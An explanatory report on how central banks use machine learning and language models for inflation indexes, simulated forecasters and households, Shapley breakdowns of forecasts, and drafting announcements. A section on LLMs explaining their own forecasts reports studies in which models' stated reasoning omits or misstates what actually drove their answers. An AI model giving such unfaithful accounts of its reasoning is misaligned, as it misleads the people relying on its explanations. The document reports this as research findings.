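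Suppose 100 of 1,000 surveyed firms report a price rise, and a model classifies both kinds of answer correctly 90% of the time. It correctly labels 90 of those 100 firms as reporting a rise, but wrongly gives the same label to 90 of the other 900. The index then shows 18% of firms reporting a rise instead of 10%, and half of the firms it counts reported none.

In general, if *p* is the true share, *s* is the share of real price rises that the model labels correctly, and *f* is the share of the other answers that it labels correctly, the measured share *m* is

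$$m=s\,p+(1-f)(1-p)$$

Surveying more firms doesn't help, since the same error rates would produce 18% from 100,000 answers.

Now suppose the developer updates the model so that it is right 95% of the time on firms that report no rise. It wrongly labels 45 of the 900 firms instead of 90, and the measured share drops to 13.5%. The committee would see the share of firms raising prices fall by a quarter, although no firm had changed its answer. The model's overall accuracy rose from 90% to 94.5%, so the developer could truthfully call the update an improvement.

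Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because a model that always answered "no rise" would be right 90% of the time here too, even though its index would always be zero.

Staff can undo the distortion if they know the two rates. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p=\frac{m-(1-f)}{s+f-1}$$

Before the update this is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10%. After the update, the bank has to use the new value of *f*. If it keeps the old one, the correction makes the error worse:

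| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Measured share | 18% | 13.5% |
| Corrected with the old rates | 10% | 4.4% |
| Corrected with new rates | 10% | 10% |

To estimate *s* and *f*, economists label a random sample of answers by hand and compare their labels with the model's. If they label 400 answers out of 5,000, about 40 will be real price rises and 360 will not. From that sample, they can estimate that the true share is between roughly 6% and 14%, and an honest briefing would give that range next to the 10%.

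The 400 hand labels alone would have given a slightly narrower range, about 7% to 13%, so this correction gains nothing in a single month. It saves work in later months, when staff can correct the new answers with the same two rates and label nothing by hand. That works only while the rates stay the same, which is why an unnoticed model update is so damaging.

Re-checking takes little work if the bank has kept its labelled sample. Staff run the new model on the same 400 answers, and in this example its errors on the 360 firms without a price rise would fall from 36 to 18. They should then rescore the earlier months with it too, so that the whole series uses one model. The sample also needs new answers from time to time, because the error rates of an unchanged model may shift as firms start to write about new subjects or use AI to write their comments.

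An index with three labels has a similar problem. Suppose 40% of posts point to higher inflation, 20% to lower and 40% to neither, so the balance of higher over lower is +20. A model that labels 80% of each group correctly, and splits its errors evenly between the other two labels, will report a balance of +14 and understate every rise and fall in the balance by 30%. This matters more when a committee reads the index directly than when the index only feeds a forecasting equation, because the equation's coefficients adjust to a constant distortion.

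### Simulated professional forecasters

Some economists have gone further and used LLMs to produce the survey answers. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) imitated the American survey, which the Philadelphia Fed runs every quarter with about 40 participants. The published forecasts are anonymous, but the Philadelphia Fed thanks most participants by name. The researchers looked up their education, job, employer and country of origin, and told GPT-4o mini to answer as each of them. They also gave the model the economic data available at the time of each survey and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and told it to use no later information.

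The simulated panel's median forecast was close to the human panel's for most of 1999 to 2023. The two medians for consumer price inflation four quarters ahead typically differed by 0.01 percentage points. The simulated forecasts were often more accurate. Their average error for the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the human panel. Results for the current quarter were mixed.

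Hindsight may explain some of this. The Fed kept its policy rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, while professional forecasters kept expecting it to rise. The simulated panel's forecasts stayed near zero until the increases began. A model that had learned the actual rates from its training data would make the same forecasts, but so would one that predicted no change.

Hansen and colleagues tried to rule out recall by asking the model to state past values directly, and report that its errors were on average 16 times larger than in its nowcasts. But the nowcasting prompt contained recent data and the previous median, which make small errors easy to achieve. A model could also have learned that there was a deep recession in 2009 without being able to state the level of GDP that year. In a test on 2024, after the model's training data ended, the human median was often more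 accurate than the simulated one, but four quarters are too few to be conclusive.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the human forecasts in its prompt. They removed the inputs in stages. Errors for real GDP were 4–15% higher than with the full prompt when they removed the biographies, 8–37% higher when they also removed the current data, and 53–757% higher when they also removed the previous medians. The last version had no information about the current economy, so a large error isn't surprising. The test doesn't show how the model would do with current data but without the medians.

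Paredes (2025), who discussed the study at a Bank of Spain conference, asked why the researchers hadn't given the same survey information to other kinds of models. A simple equation that combined last quarter's median with the latest data might do as well as the LLM. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the LLM adds.

### Thousands of forecasters with one opinion

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), then at the Bank of Italy, ran a similar test on the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Prompting for Policy*. They chose 2,368 descriptions of economists from a public collection and had GPT-4o answer as each one in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. GPT-4o's median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's. For inflation in the next calendar year, its average error was 0.95 points, against the panel's 1.00.

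But the simulated forecasters' predictions hardly differed. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the forecasts within a round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Human panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.164 | 0.030 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.243 | 0.041 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.210 | 0.009 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.582 | 0.024 |

The personas also made no significant difference to accuracy. When the researchers removed the descriptions and sent the same prompt 100 times, the average error changed by 0.01 points. The 2,368 forecasters were in effect one forecaster. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about a thousandth of a point for current-year inflation, while the forecast typically missed by 0.2 points.

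Central banks use surveys partly to learn how much respondents disagree. If long-term inflation forecasts begin to spread out, expectations may be losing their anchor even though the median is still at 2%. A simulated panel whose long-term forecasts differ by a hundredth of a percentage point would probably not show that change.

Hansen and colleagues state in a summary of their study that their panel does reproduce the spread of the human forecasts. Their February 2025 paper, however, reports significant differences in the spread and shape of the two sets of forecasts, with larger differences four quarters ahead. Real biographies may produce more varied forecasts than generic descriptions, but the two studies also used different models, countries and prompts.

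### Simulated households

Households are harder to imitate than forecasters because their views of inflation depend on what they buy and remember. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT answered the Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey as a representative set of British households around the inflation surge of 2022. The prompts gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else, because households tend to give food and energy too much weight in judging inflation. One sample prompt put food inflation at 17% and energy inflation at about 88%.

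Evidence from other surveys suggests caution. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in early work, GPT-3's simulated answers to an American election survey had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones. But *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that later research found simulated answers can have a plausible average and still distort the variation between people and the links between their answers. The order and labelling of the answer options can also change the results.

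Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Giving the models a detailed description of each respondent did not clearly improve the overall match with the real answers, and often made it worse. Most questions changed little, but a few questions and underrepresented groups were distorted much more. Such distortions would be a serious fault in an inflation survey. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food and energy, so a central bank particularly needs to know when their expectations move differently from everyone else's.

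### When fewer people answer surveys

Falling response rates make simulated survey panels attractive. By the summer of 2023, Britain's statistics office was getting answers from fewer than one in five of the households it approached for its Labour Force Survey, and it suspended its usual estimates for several months. A simulated panel has no nonresponse, is cheap to run, can take a new question the same day, and can produce forecasts between quarterly rounds. Economists could use one to find confusing questions in a draft questionnaire, where a mistake would do little harm.

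Using simulated answers to fill gaps in the published survey is much riskier. If half of the ECB's panel stopped responding and staff replaced them with simulated forecasters who had the same average view, the standard deviation for current-year inflation would fall from 0.164 to about 0.118, based on the figures in the table. Disagreement would appear to drop by more than a quarter because the simulated answers vary much less than the real ones.

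The simulation may also get worse as the real survey shrinks. If Hansen and colleagues are right that the previous human median is its most valuable input, a model that replaced the whole panel would soon be using its own forecasts from the quarter before instead. Its results might then fail to reflect a change in people's views, which is mainly what a central bank runs the survey to detect.

A bank could correct simulated answers the way it corrects a text index, by comparing them with a sample of real answers to the same question. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* takes this approach for consumer research and uses the real answers to decide whether to trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it. The bank would still have to survey people regularly, since an old comparison can't show whether their views have changed. It might learn more by spending the simulation money on persuading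 nonrespondents to answer.

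## Explaining a forecast from an opaque model

Suppose staff raise their inflation forecast for next year from 2% to 3%. The committee may leave rates alone if the cause is a jump in oil prices that will probably fade, but the case for a rate increase is stronger if the cause is faster wage growth, which tends to last. So the members need to know which forces moved the forecast, by how much, and whether the link makes economic sense.

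Staff can explain a linear equation's forecast using its coefficients. They multiply each coefficient by how far its input is from average to get that input's contribution, and a committee member who thinks the coefficient on wage growth is too high can say so.

A random forest has no coefficients. Each of its 500 trees has its own thresholds, and the effect of wage growth on a month's forecast depends on the earlier splits in each tree. Staff could follow one tree by hand, but not 500. A neural network's weights are no easier to interpret, since none of them represents wages alone. The BIS warns that this opacity makes it hard to communicate why inflation is forecast to rise.

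ECB staff still forecast GDP growth mainly with linear equations, partly because an opaque model's forecasts are harder to explain. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) describes the linear approach as easy to interpret and communicate. Every two weeks, staff break down the change in the forecast into "news", the gap between each new figure and the model's prediction for it. The forecast for the third quarter of 2025 dipped just below 0.2% in mid-October, which staff could trace to weak figures for industrial production and services. Even this breakdown leaves a remainder, which covers data revisions and re-estimated coefficients and accounted for most of an upward revision in September.

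### Dividing a forecast between wages and energy prices

Shapley values are the usual way to explain a random forest's forecast. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between this month's forecast and the model's average forecast.

Take a model with only two inputs, which makes these inflation forecasts:

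| | Low energy prices | High energy prices |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage growth | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| High wage growth | 2.2% | 3.8% |

High wage growth adds 0.6 points when energy prices are low and 1.8 points when they are high, an interaction that no single coefficient can describe. It may arise because firms pass on wage costs faster when their energy bills are rising too.

Suppose past months were spread evenly over the four cells, so the average forecast was 2.4%. This month both inputs are high and the forecast is 3.8%, which leaves 1.4 points to divide between them. Staff work out the forecast "without" an input by averaging over that input's past values. If they know only that wage growth is high, the forecast is (2.2 + 3.8) / 2, or 3.0%. If they know only that energy prices are high, it is (2.0 + 3.8) / 2, or 2.9%.

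The contribution of each input depends on which one staff add first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

| Order | Wages add | Energy prices add |
|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 | 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8 |
| Energy prices first | 3.8 − 2.9 = 0.9 | 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The two contributions add up to exactly 1.4 points. With *p* inputs in a set *N*, the Shapley value of input *j* is

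$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v(S)* is the average forecast when staff know only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

Lenza and colleagues note that in a linear model with unrelated inputs, the formula gives the coefficient times the input's deviation from its average, which is how staff already read a linear equation. The formula also never leaves a remainder, which is one reason *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) calls the method the "gold standard" in economics.

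The 60 inputs to the ECB's model can form more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to calculate one by one. ECB researchers use an algorithm that exploits the structure of the model's trees, while Czech researchers approximate the contributions with 400 random draws per forecast. Both teams then add up the contributions within broad categories, such as wages or commodity prices.

### Breakdowns at the ECB and the Czech National Bank

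Arce and colleagues report that wages and selling price expectations were the key forces behind the 2025 revisions to the ECB's projections for core inflation. This matters for interest rates because pay settlements and firms' pricing plans are harder to dismiss as temporary than a jump in oil prices. Their post doesn't give the size of either contribution, so outsiders can't judge how much more they mattered than the other inputs.

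In an earlier exercise, *Selling price expectations for services*, Bobeica, Paredes and colleagues (2024) added a survey of service firms to the forest and forecast services inflation three months ahead. The survey ranked 13th on average among 60 inputs up to September 2021 and fifth afterwards. Its contribution also jumped once the balance of firms planning price increases passed a certain level. The researchers suggest that, because the survey asks only whether prices will rise, fall or stay the same, it may reflect how often firms change their prices, which mattered much more during the surge. Staff can test an explanation like this against other data on price changes.

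At the Czech National Bank, Blaha and colleagues break down the 95th percentile of the forecast, their measure of upside risk. From 2012 to 2017 it depended mostly on domestic activity, and shortly before the pandemic foreign influences became more important. At the peak of the inflation surge, inflation expectations contributed most. In the latest forecasts, activity and producer prices contribute more than before. Their charts use the absolute size of each contribution, so they don't show whether a group of variables pushed the forecast up or down.

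The study also splits the same risk by type of price, and the result for 2022 and 2023 looks quite different. Fuel prices contributed most in some periods of that split, but commodity and energy indicators have only a modest share in the Shapley breakdown. Blaha and colleagues think the expectations surveys already reflected the news about commodity prices.

The two accounts imply different policies. If the risk comes from fuel, there is less need for higher rates, as the researchers argue, but if it comes from expectations losing their anchor, there is more. The forest can't show which account is right. The bank's governor, a co-author of the study, argued for a hawkish policy in a lecture on 30 April 2026, but he based that case on years of very low interest rates, budget deficits and a cost shock (Michl, 2026, *Governor’s Lecture at MIT*).

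### Contributions are not causes

Both research teams warn against reading the breakdowns as causal. A Shapley value describes how the model uses an input, and the model may use it only as a sign of something else, as it does with the three-month interest rate, which ranks first in the ECB's forest. Building permits rank second for headline inflation six months ahead, above unemployment and every survey of price expectations. A committee member could reasonably ask why, but couldn't find out from the ranking.

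When inputs move together, models that make the same forecast can also give different explanations for it. Suppose oil prices and selling price expectations have always risen and fallen in step. One model uses only oil, another uses only expectations, and a third gives each half the weight, yet all three make identical forecasts. When the forecast is one point above average, the breakdown attributes the whole point to oil in the first model, the whole point to expectations in the second, and half a point to each in the third. Staff would tell the committee about a supply shock, a loss of confidence in the target, or a mixture of both, depending on which model they happened to build.

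This seems to have happened in the euro area too. Lenza and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2022 the forest relied mostly on inflation expectations and producer prices, while commodity prices contributed a negligible amount, although energy costs had started the surge. Adding up contributions within groups solves the problem only when the related inputs are in the same group, and here they were not.

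The choice of reference period also changes the breakdown. Blaha and colleagues compare every month with 2005–2019 to keep their breakdowns consistent over time. In the two-input example, if all the reference months had low wage growth and low energy prices, the average forecast would be 1.6%. The same 3.8% forecast would then include 1.2 percentage points from wages instead of 0.75.

### How much the explanations vary

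In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) trained one random forest on American data as first published and another on the revised data. The two forests were similarly accurate, but the explanations of their forecasts differed a great deal. The PCE price index, the Fed's preferred inflation measure, ranked first of nine inputs in the revised data, with an average contribution of 0.78 points. In the first-published data it ranked sixth, with 0.04 points, and the forest relied on the consumer price index instead.

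The twenty-fold difference is probably exaggerated. The study reports a revision of 11.1 points to annual PCE inflation, a rate that has moved within a range of about 9 points since 2000. The study may have mixed index figures with different base years. But even if the early PCE series was faulty, the result shows that a forest can easily replace one price index with another without losing enough accuracy to alert staff.

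Similar results come from outside central banking. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of business research, compared models with nearly identical accuracy and found that the same input ranked first in one and 11th of 20 in another. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) cites several studies in which different explanation methods gave significantly different results for the same model's output.

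The variation isn't always large. In *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024), a study of Chinese GDP growth, most models ranked their inputs in much the same order from 2006 to 2023. The exceptions were factor models, which compress the inputs first. For Czech inflation, *The Drivers of CPI Components*, a Charles University thesis, compares a forest with a linear method whose coefficients change over time. The two methods agreed moderately well on what drove inflation, but mainly because of 2022. Staff could run the same check by training several models of similar accuracy and reporting only the drivers that appear in all of them.

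A large contribution doesn't mean that an input improved the forecast, either. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure contributions to accuracy. The researchers sorted detailed price data into five groups, ran the model with all 32 combinations and measured how much each group reduced the average error. A group that made forecasts worse got a negative value. With 32 combinations the calculation is exact, and a central bank could publish these values next to the usual breakdown.

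### When an LLM explains its own forecast

An LLM can explain its forecast, for example by writing that inflation will reach 3.1% because wages are rising and firms are passing on energy costs. But it generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation need not match how it arrived at 3.1%. In the fake date test, DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations sounded like ordinary economics even though its forecasts changed with the date.

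*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested LLMs on predicting values from tables and compared the rules the models gave as explanations with the patterns in the data. The rules didn't match the data in 14 of 20 tasks. The models gave both accurate predictions and a suitable rule in only a few tasks.

Other researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of cases. In a later comparison of 12 open-weight models, the share of explanations that reflected what had influenced the answer ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted this share better than model size did, so a central bank can't assume that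 a larger model will explain itself more accurately.

These explanations still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict an LLM's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best LLMs they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is a good reason to read an LLM's explanation of its forecast, but not to present that explanation to a committee as the cause of the forecast.

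A safer approach is to ignore the LLM's explanation and change its inputs. Staff can raise the wage figure in the prompt by a point, collect 100 replies for each version and see how far the average forecast moves. If they split the inputs into five groups, testing all 32 combinations would take 3,200 replies and give Shapley values for the LLM itself. An LLM may fill in a missing figure from memory, so staff would need to replace figures with typical values instead of deleting them.

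### Is staff judgement any clearer?

A random forest's opacity counts against it only if the alternative is clearer, and the official projections aren't fully transparent either. They combine mostly linear models with judgement. An economist who adds 0.2 percentage points because firms seem quicker to raise prices may have weighed many considerations, and may even have chosen the number before the reason. Lenza and colleagues could break down the forest's forecasts input by input. For the official projections, they inferred the role of judgement from the gap between the projections and their own linear benchmark, but that gap doesn't show which inputs the staff considered.

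A random forest's forecast is easier to re-examine than one that staff reached through discussion. Anyone with the code and the data can rerun a 2022 forecast with lower wage growth and see what changes. But economists can answer follow-up questions and describe how a cost increase feeds through to shop prices. The committee needs this kind of explanation when it gives the public reasons for its decisions.

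A central bank could make judgement less opaque by recording the size of each adjustment, the reason for it and who made it. After a few years, staff could calculate which kinds of adjustment had improved the projections. ECB staff already put numbers on their judgements of risk in an internal survey, according to Arce and colleagues.

### What simpler models cost in accuracy

The ECB researchers' benchmark, an average of 500 linear models, is very nearly one linear equation, so staff could read its coefficients. Using it instead of the forest would have reduced accuracy very little, since the forest's density forecasts were at most about 5% more accurate for core inflation and no better for headline inflation.

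The loss of accuracy was greater in the Czech tests. The linear models' typical errors were 7–13% larger than those of the reweighted forest at three to nine months, and about the same at twelve. A still simpler equation, which uses only inflation's last three values, had errors 6–16% larger. That equation is easy to understand, but it can't show a committee whether wages or energy prices are behind a forecast, because it includes neither.

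Staff can also build the explanation into a more flexible model. The BIS describes a neural network that splits services inflation into inertia, expectations, external price pressures and the output gap (the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain). If each force has its own part of the network and the model adds up the results, staff can see each contribution directly. But such a model can't capture an interaction like the one between wages and energy prices in the example.

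Eraslan and colleagues report that, in tests from 2022 to mid-2025, the ECB's forest predicted GDP growth less accurately than the linear equations early in the forecasting period and more accurately towards the end of the quarter. Over a longer period starting in 2017, the forest did slightly worse. They keep the linear equations as the main model and use the forest, with its Shapley values, as a cross-check.

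## Drafting and testing announcements with language models

A committee has to explain its rate decisions, and investors study the explanations closely. On 28 January 2004 the Fed left its policy rate unchanged, as markets had fully expected. But its statement no longer said that low rates could last "for a considerable period", and said instead that the committee could be "patient" about raising them. Investors concluded that rate increases would start sooner. In the half-hour around the announcement, the yield on two-year US government bonds jumped by 0.20 percentage points and the five-year yield by 0.25, as much as the Fed usually moves its own rate. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, found no larger reaction to a Fed announcement in fourteen years of data.

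"Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?" (2005) splits the market's reaction to each Federal Reserve announcement since 1990 into a surprise about the current rate and a change in the path investors expected over the next year. The expected path, which the paper associates mainly with the Fed's statements, accounted for 75–90% of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year Treasury yields. Rate changes still matter, but investors have usually priced them in by the time of the vote, often because of an earlier statement.

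Central banks often write a statement by editing the previous one, which makes any change easy to spot. Ehrmann and Talmi (2020), in *Starting from a blank page?*, studied the Bank of Canada, whose drafting process varied over time. Statements that closely resembled the last one calmed markets. But when a substantial change followed a run of similar statements, volatility rose, because investors had learned to expect only minor edits. Anyone drafting a statement with an LLM must therefore control both what the text means and how far its wording departs from the last one.

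### Routine use and pilots

The Deutsche Bundesbank has the clearest case of routine use. It regularly scores ECB press conferences and speeches with its own tool, MILA (Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent). It also checks selected speeches by its president, Joachim Nagel, before publication, which shows staff how the text they wrote is likely to come across. Nagel said in November 2025 that AI does not prepare the speeches, according to Koranyi's *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches* (2025).

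Most other named examples are trials. The Bank of Italy tested LLM summaries of its *Economic Bulletin* on readers. FStech's early article *ECB experiments with ChatGPT-style GenAI* lists summarising, drafting briefings and improving staff texts among the uses the ECB was exploring. The ECB has also used machine translation to help it publish in Europeans' own languages.

In a survey of 19 Asia-Pacific central banks, nine had AI tools in their communications departments. The SEACEN Centre, a research and training centre for the region's central banks, reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), but does not identify the banks or distinguish routine use from pilots for this task. One respondent had approved Microsoft Copilot for drafting in every department, and its IT team was experimenting with chatbots that draw their answers from the bank's public website.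 Another said that AI summaries of research and meeting minutes had freed staff for more valuable work. These texts are mostly internal, so poor wording in them does little harm.

### How the Bundesbank scores tone

MILA first uses an LLM to read the staff projections and establish whether inflation is likely to be too high or too low, then to read the ECB's decisions and establish the intended policy stance. With that context, it labels each sentence as hawkish, moderately hawkish, neutral, moderately dovish or dovish. The context can change the label. *Monetary Policy Communication According to Artificial Intelligence* (Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that defence and infrastructure spending could raise inflation. MILA labels it hawkish when inflation risks are on the upside, but only moderately hawkish when inflation is below target.

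A formula then combines the labels:

$$\text{score}=\frac{H-D+\tfrac12(MH-MD)}{H+D+MH+MD}$$

Here *H* and *D* are the numbers of hawkish and dovish sentences, and *MH* and *MD* the numbers of moderately hawkish and moderately dovish ones. The score runs from −1 to +1. Suppose a speech has 6 hawkish sentences, 4 moderately hawkish, 3 dovish, 2 moderately dovish and 45 neutral. Its score is (3 + 1) / 15, or 0.27. If the speaker cuts one dovish sentence, the score rises to 5 / 14, or 0.36.

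That is a large change in the score for one sentence in sixty. In the 350 ECB speeches that Geiger and colleagues analysed, a one-point rise in inflation was associated with a 0.06 to 0.13 increase in the score, depending on the specification. Neutral sentences don't count, so the score of a long, mostly neutral speech depends on a few labels. Staff would learn more from the list of labelled sentences than from the overall score.

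The Bundesbank team tested the labels on minutes from eastern European central banks. MILA labelled 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 43% for an older method that counts words from a fixed list. Repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of about 0.98, while asking an LLM to score a whole document at once gave correlations as low as 0.6. But the test sentences came without context, so the test didn't measure how well MILA uses context, its main advantage over simpler tools. The team was still building a suitable test for euro area texts. The results also come from Llama 3.1 70B, but by then the Bundesbank was using the smaller Gemma 3 27B and planned to move to GPT-5. Each switch could shift the scores, as with any text index.

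MILA can also help explain a market reaction afterwards. In October 2022 the ECB raised its rates by 0.75 percentage points, yet the yield on two-year German government bonds fell by 0.20 percentage points. MILA rated the tone of that day's statement as extremely negative, which suggests that investors paid more attention to the gloomy outlook than to the rate increase. This reading is plausible, but the researchers knew about the fall in yields when they chose the case. Predicting such a reaction from a draft is harder.

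### Testing a draft on simulated traders

A central bank can't publish a draft to see what happens, so some economists propose trying it on an LLM that plays the part of the market. The procedure would go like this:

1. Staff write two versions of a statement that differ in one phrase.
2. The LLM makes up a panel of traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading a text.
3. Each simulated trader reads one version and forecasts interest rates at several maturities.
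4. Staff repeat the exercise many times for each version, because the replies vary from run to run.
5. They compare the average forecasts, which show where the wording pushes rates, and the spread of the forecasts, which shows how differently the traders understood it.

Here is an invented result for the two phrases of 2004:

| | "Considerable period" | "Patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of the two-year rate | 1.70% | 1.85% |
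| Standard deviation across the traders | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The traders disagree equally about both versions, but the second raises their forecasts by 0.15 points. A committee that didn't mean to signal earlier increases would go back to the first version.

In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025, updated May 2026), Collodel, of the Central Bank of Malta, tested the idea on 293 ECB press conferences held between June 1998 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated 30 traders who read each transcript and forecast the three-month, two-year and ten-year rates on overnight index swaps, contracts whose prices reflect the short-term rates investors expect. Collodel averaged the spread of the 30 forecasts over ten runs and compared it with the gap between the highest and lowest actual swap rates on the following day.

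The correlation was 0.53 for the two-year rate, 0.46 for the ten-year and 0.38 for the three-month. For simpler measures, such as text length, reading difficulty or the number of hedging words, it never exceeded 0.23. Markets are often volatile for weeks at a time, so Collodel also checked whether the simulation merely picked out turbulent periods. Volatility in the three days before a conference explained 25% of the variation in volatility afterwards, and adding the simulated disagreement raised this to 38%.

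Gemini's training text runs to January 2025, so it had probably read about the market's reaction to most of these conferences. Telling it to ignore later events offers little protection, given how badly LLMs did in the fake date test. Only ten conferences took place after the cutoff. The correlation for these was 0.43, but it pools all three maturities, and ten-year rates swing more than three-month rates both in the simulation and in the market. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the model's knowledge of that general pattern rather than its reading of the text. With only ten independent conferences, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of zero.

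The swap-rate range is also an imperfect benchmark. It covers the day after the conference, so it misses the jump in the first half-hour and reflects other news from that day. In March 2026, actual volatility was far higher than the simulation implied because the conflict in the Middle East had escalated.

Collodel used published transcripts, including the answers to journalists' questions, which a central bank cannot script in advance. The simulated traders read each transcript without the previous statement, although real traders look for changes between the two. The study validated the spread of the forecasts, not their direction. In 2004 investors seem to have agreed on what "patient" meant, so a measure of disagreement might have given no warning.

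Comparing two versions of one statement is also much harder than ranking 293 conferences. By Collodel's estimate, about a quarter of the variation between conferences in a ten-run average is sampling noise. Staff would need roughly 200 runs of each draft to detect a difference half as large as the typical difference between conferences, and about 5,000 to detect one a tenth as large. Even 5,000 runs are affordable, since each is a single request to the model, but extra runs only make the simulated result more precise. To learn whether the market would react the same way, a bank would have to spend years recording the simulated reaction before each announcement and comparing it with the real one afterwards.

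Simulated households would probably be a worse guide than simulated traders, because simulated survey respondents hardly differ from one another. Banks can also test a text on real people quite easily, as the Bank of Italy did, unless it is a secret rate decision.

### Simulating the Fed's committee

In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulate the Fed's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, rather than the traders who react to its decisions. The language model GPT-4o plays each of the twelve voting members, using that member's biography, known policy leanings and recent speeches, along with the economic data available before the meeting. The simulated members first discuss the economy without naming a rate, then state the rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate, which passes unless at least half of the members dissent.

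The researchers ran the simulation for 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026 and compared the results with the Fed's real decisions. Before each meeting they reset it to the actual rate, statement and membership, so errors couldn't accumulate. The table gives the average error in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Meetings | Simulation | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| All 218 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
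| The 74 at which the Fed changed its rate | 12.8 | 37.0 |
| The 22 after GPT-4o's training cutoff | 9.1 | 8.0 |

The last figure in the right-hand column follows from the Fed's cuts over those 22 meetings, which total 1.75 points.

GPT-4o could state the Fed's decision from memory for 97% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation didn't rely on memory, because its error was about the same before and after the training cutoff and nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings the model recalled correctly. At four meetings in 2022, for example, the simulation raised rates by only 0.2 to 0.4 points when the Fed raised them by 0.75. These are reasonable arguments against simple copying, but at the 22 meetings after the training cutoff, the simulation did slightly worse than a forecast of no change. From September 2023, it correctly classified 18 of 23 decisions as increases,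 cuts or holds, one more than always forecasting a hold would have.

The discussion did not improve accuracy. A mechanical voting formula applied to the same members' initial opinions had a slightly smaller error of 7.5. Discussion did produce agreement. When the researchers removed the discussion, dissent rose by about 40%. The overall dissent rate isn't evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the researchers had set the threshold for dissent to match the historical rate.

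In one LLM simulation of a rate-setting committee, the US president demanded a rate cut of one percentage point. When only the chair was pressured, the other members voted down the proposal and the rate barely moved. When every member knew of a public campaign for the cut, the rate fell by about 0.10 percentage points, although the members received no new economic information. A demand for a one-point increase raised the rate by about as much. The simulated members may be imitating how people respond to public pressure, or the LLM may be drifting towards a number in its prompt. Even if the simulation predicts ordinary decisions well, that doesn't show which explanation is right, so a central bank shouldn't use it to judge how its own members would react to a speech.

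Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, built a similar simulated committee that correctly predicted the Fed's decisions at 15 of 16 meetings (93.75%) in 2023 and 2024. That is too few meetings to judge its accuracy, and lookahead bias may have inflated the result. A simulated committee might still be useful for rehearsing objections to a draft before the real members raise them, since a poor objection wastes only the time it takes to read.

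### Where drafting with an LLM can go wrong

An LLM that simplifies a statement can change its meaning without inventing anything. "Inflation is expected to return to 2% in 2028" is a forecast, while "inflation will return to 2% in 2028" sounds like a promise. Software that checks numbers and dates against the original would miss this change. Only a reader who knows why the committee chose "is expected to" would object, and readers tend to check less carefully once they are used to good drafts. Respondents to the SEACEN survey said their controls included several levels of review and limits on public-facing automation. A central bank could measure how well review works by comparing each AI draft with the approved version and counting the changes of meaning that staff caught and those noticed only after publication.

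A model asked to improve an announcement's style may replace "a considerable period" with "some time", and investors will look for a policy reason for the change. If asked to keep the text consistent with earlier statements, it may repeat a familiar phrase after the committee's view has shifted. Ehrmann and Talmi's results suggest that the repetition would keep markets calm for a while and so look successful, but that markets would jump more when the wording was eventually corrected. Araujo and colleagues also warn of content homogenisation, which is a particular danger if many central banks draft with the same few models. It seems safer for the committee to settle the sentences that carry the policy signal and use the model only on the background paragraphs.

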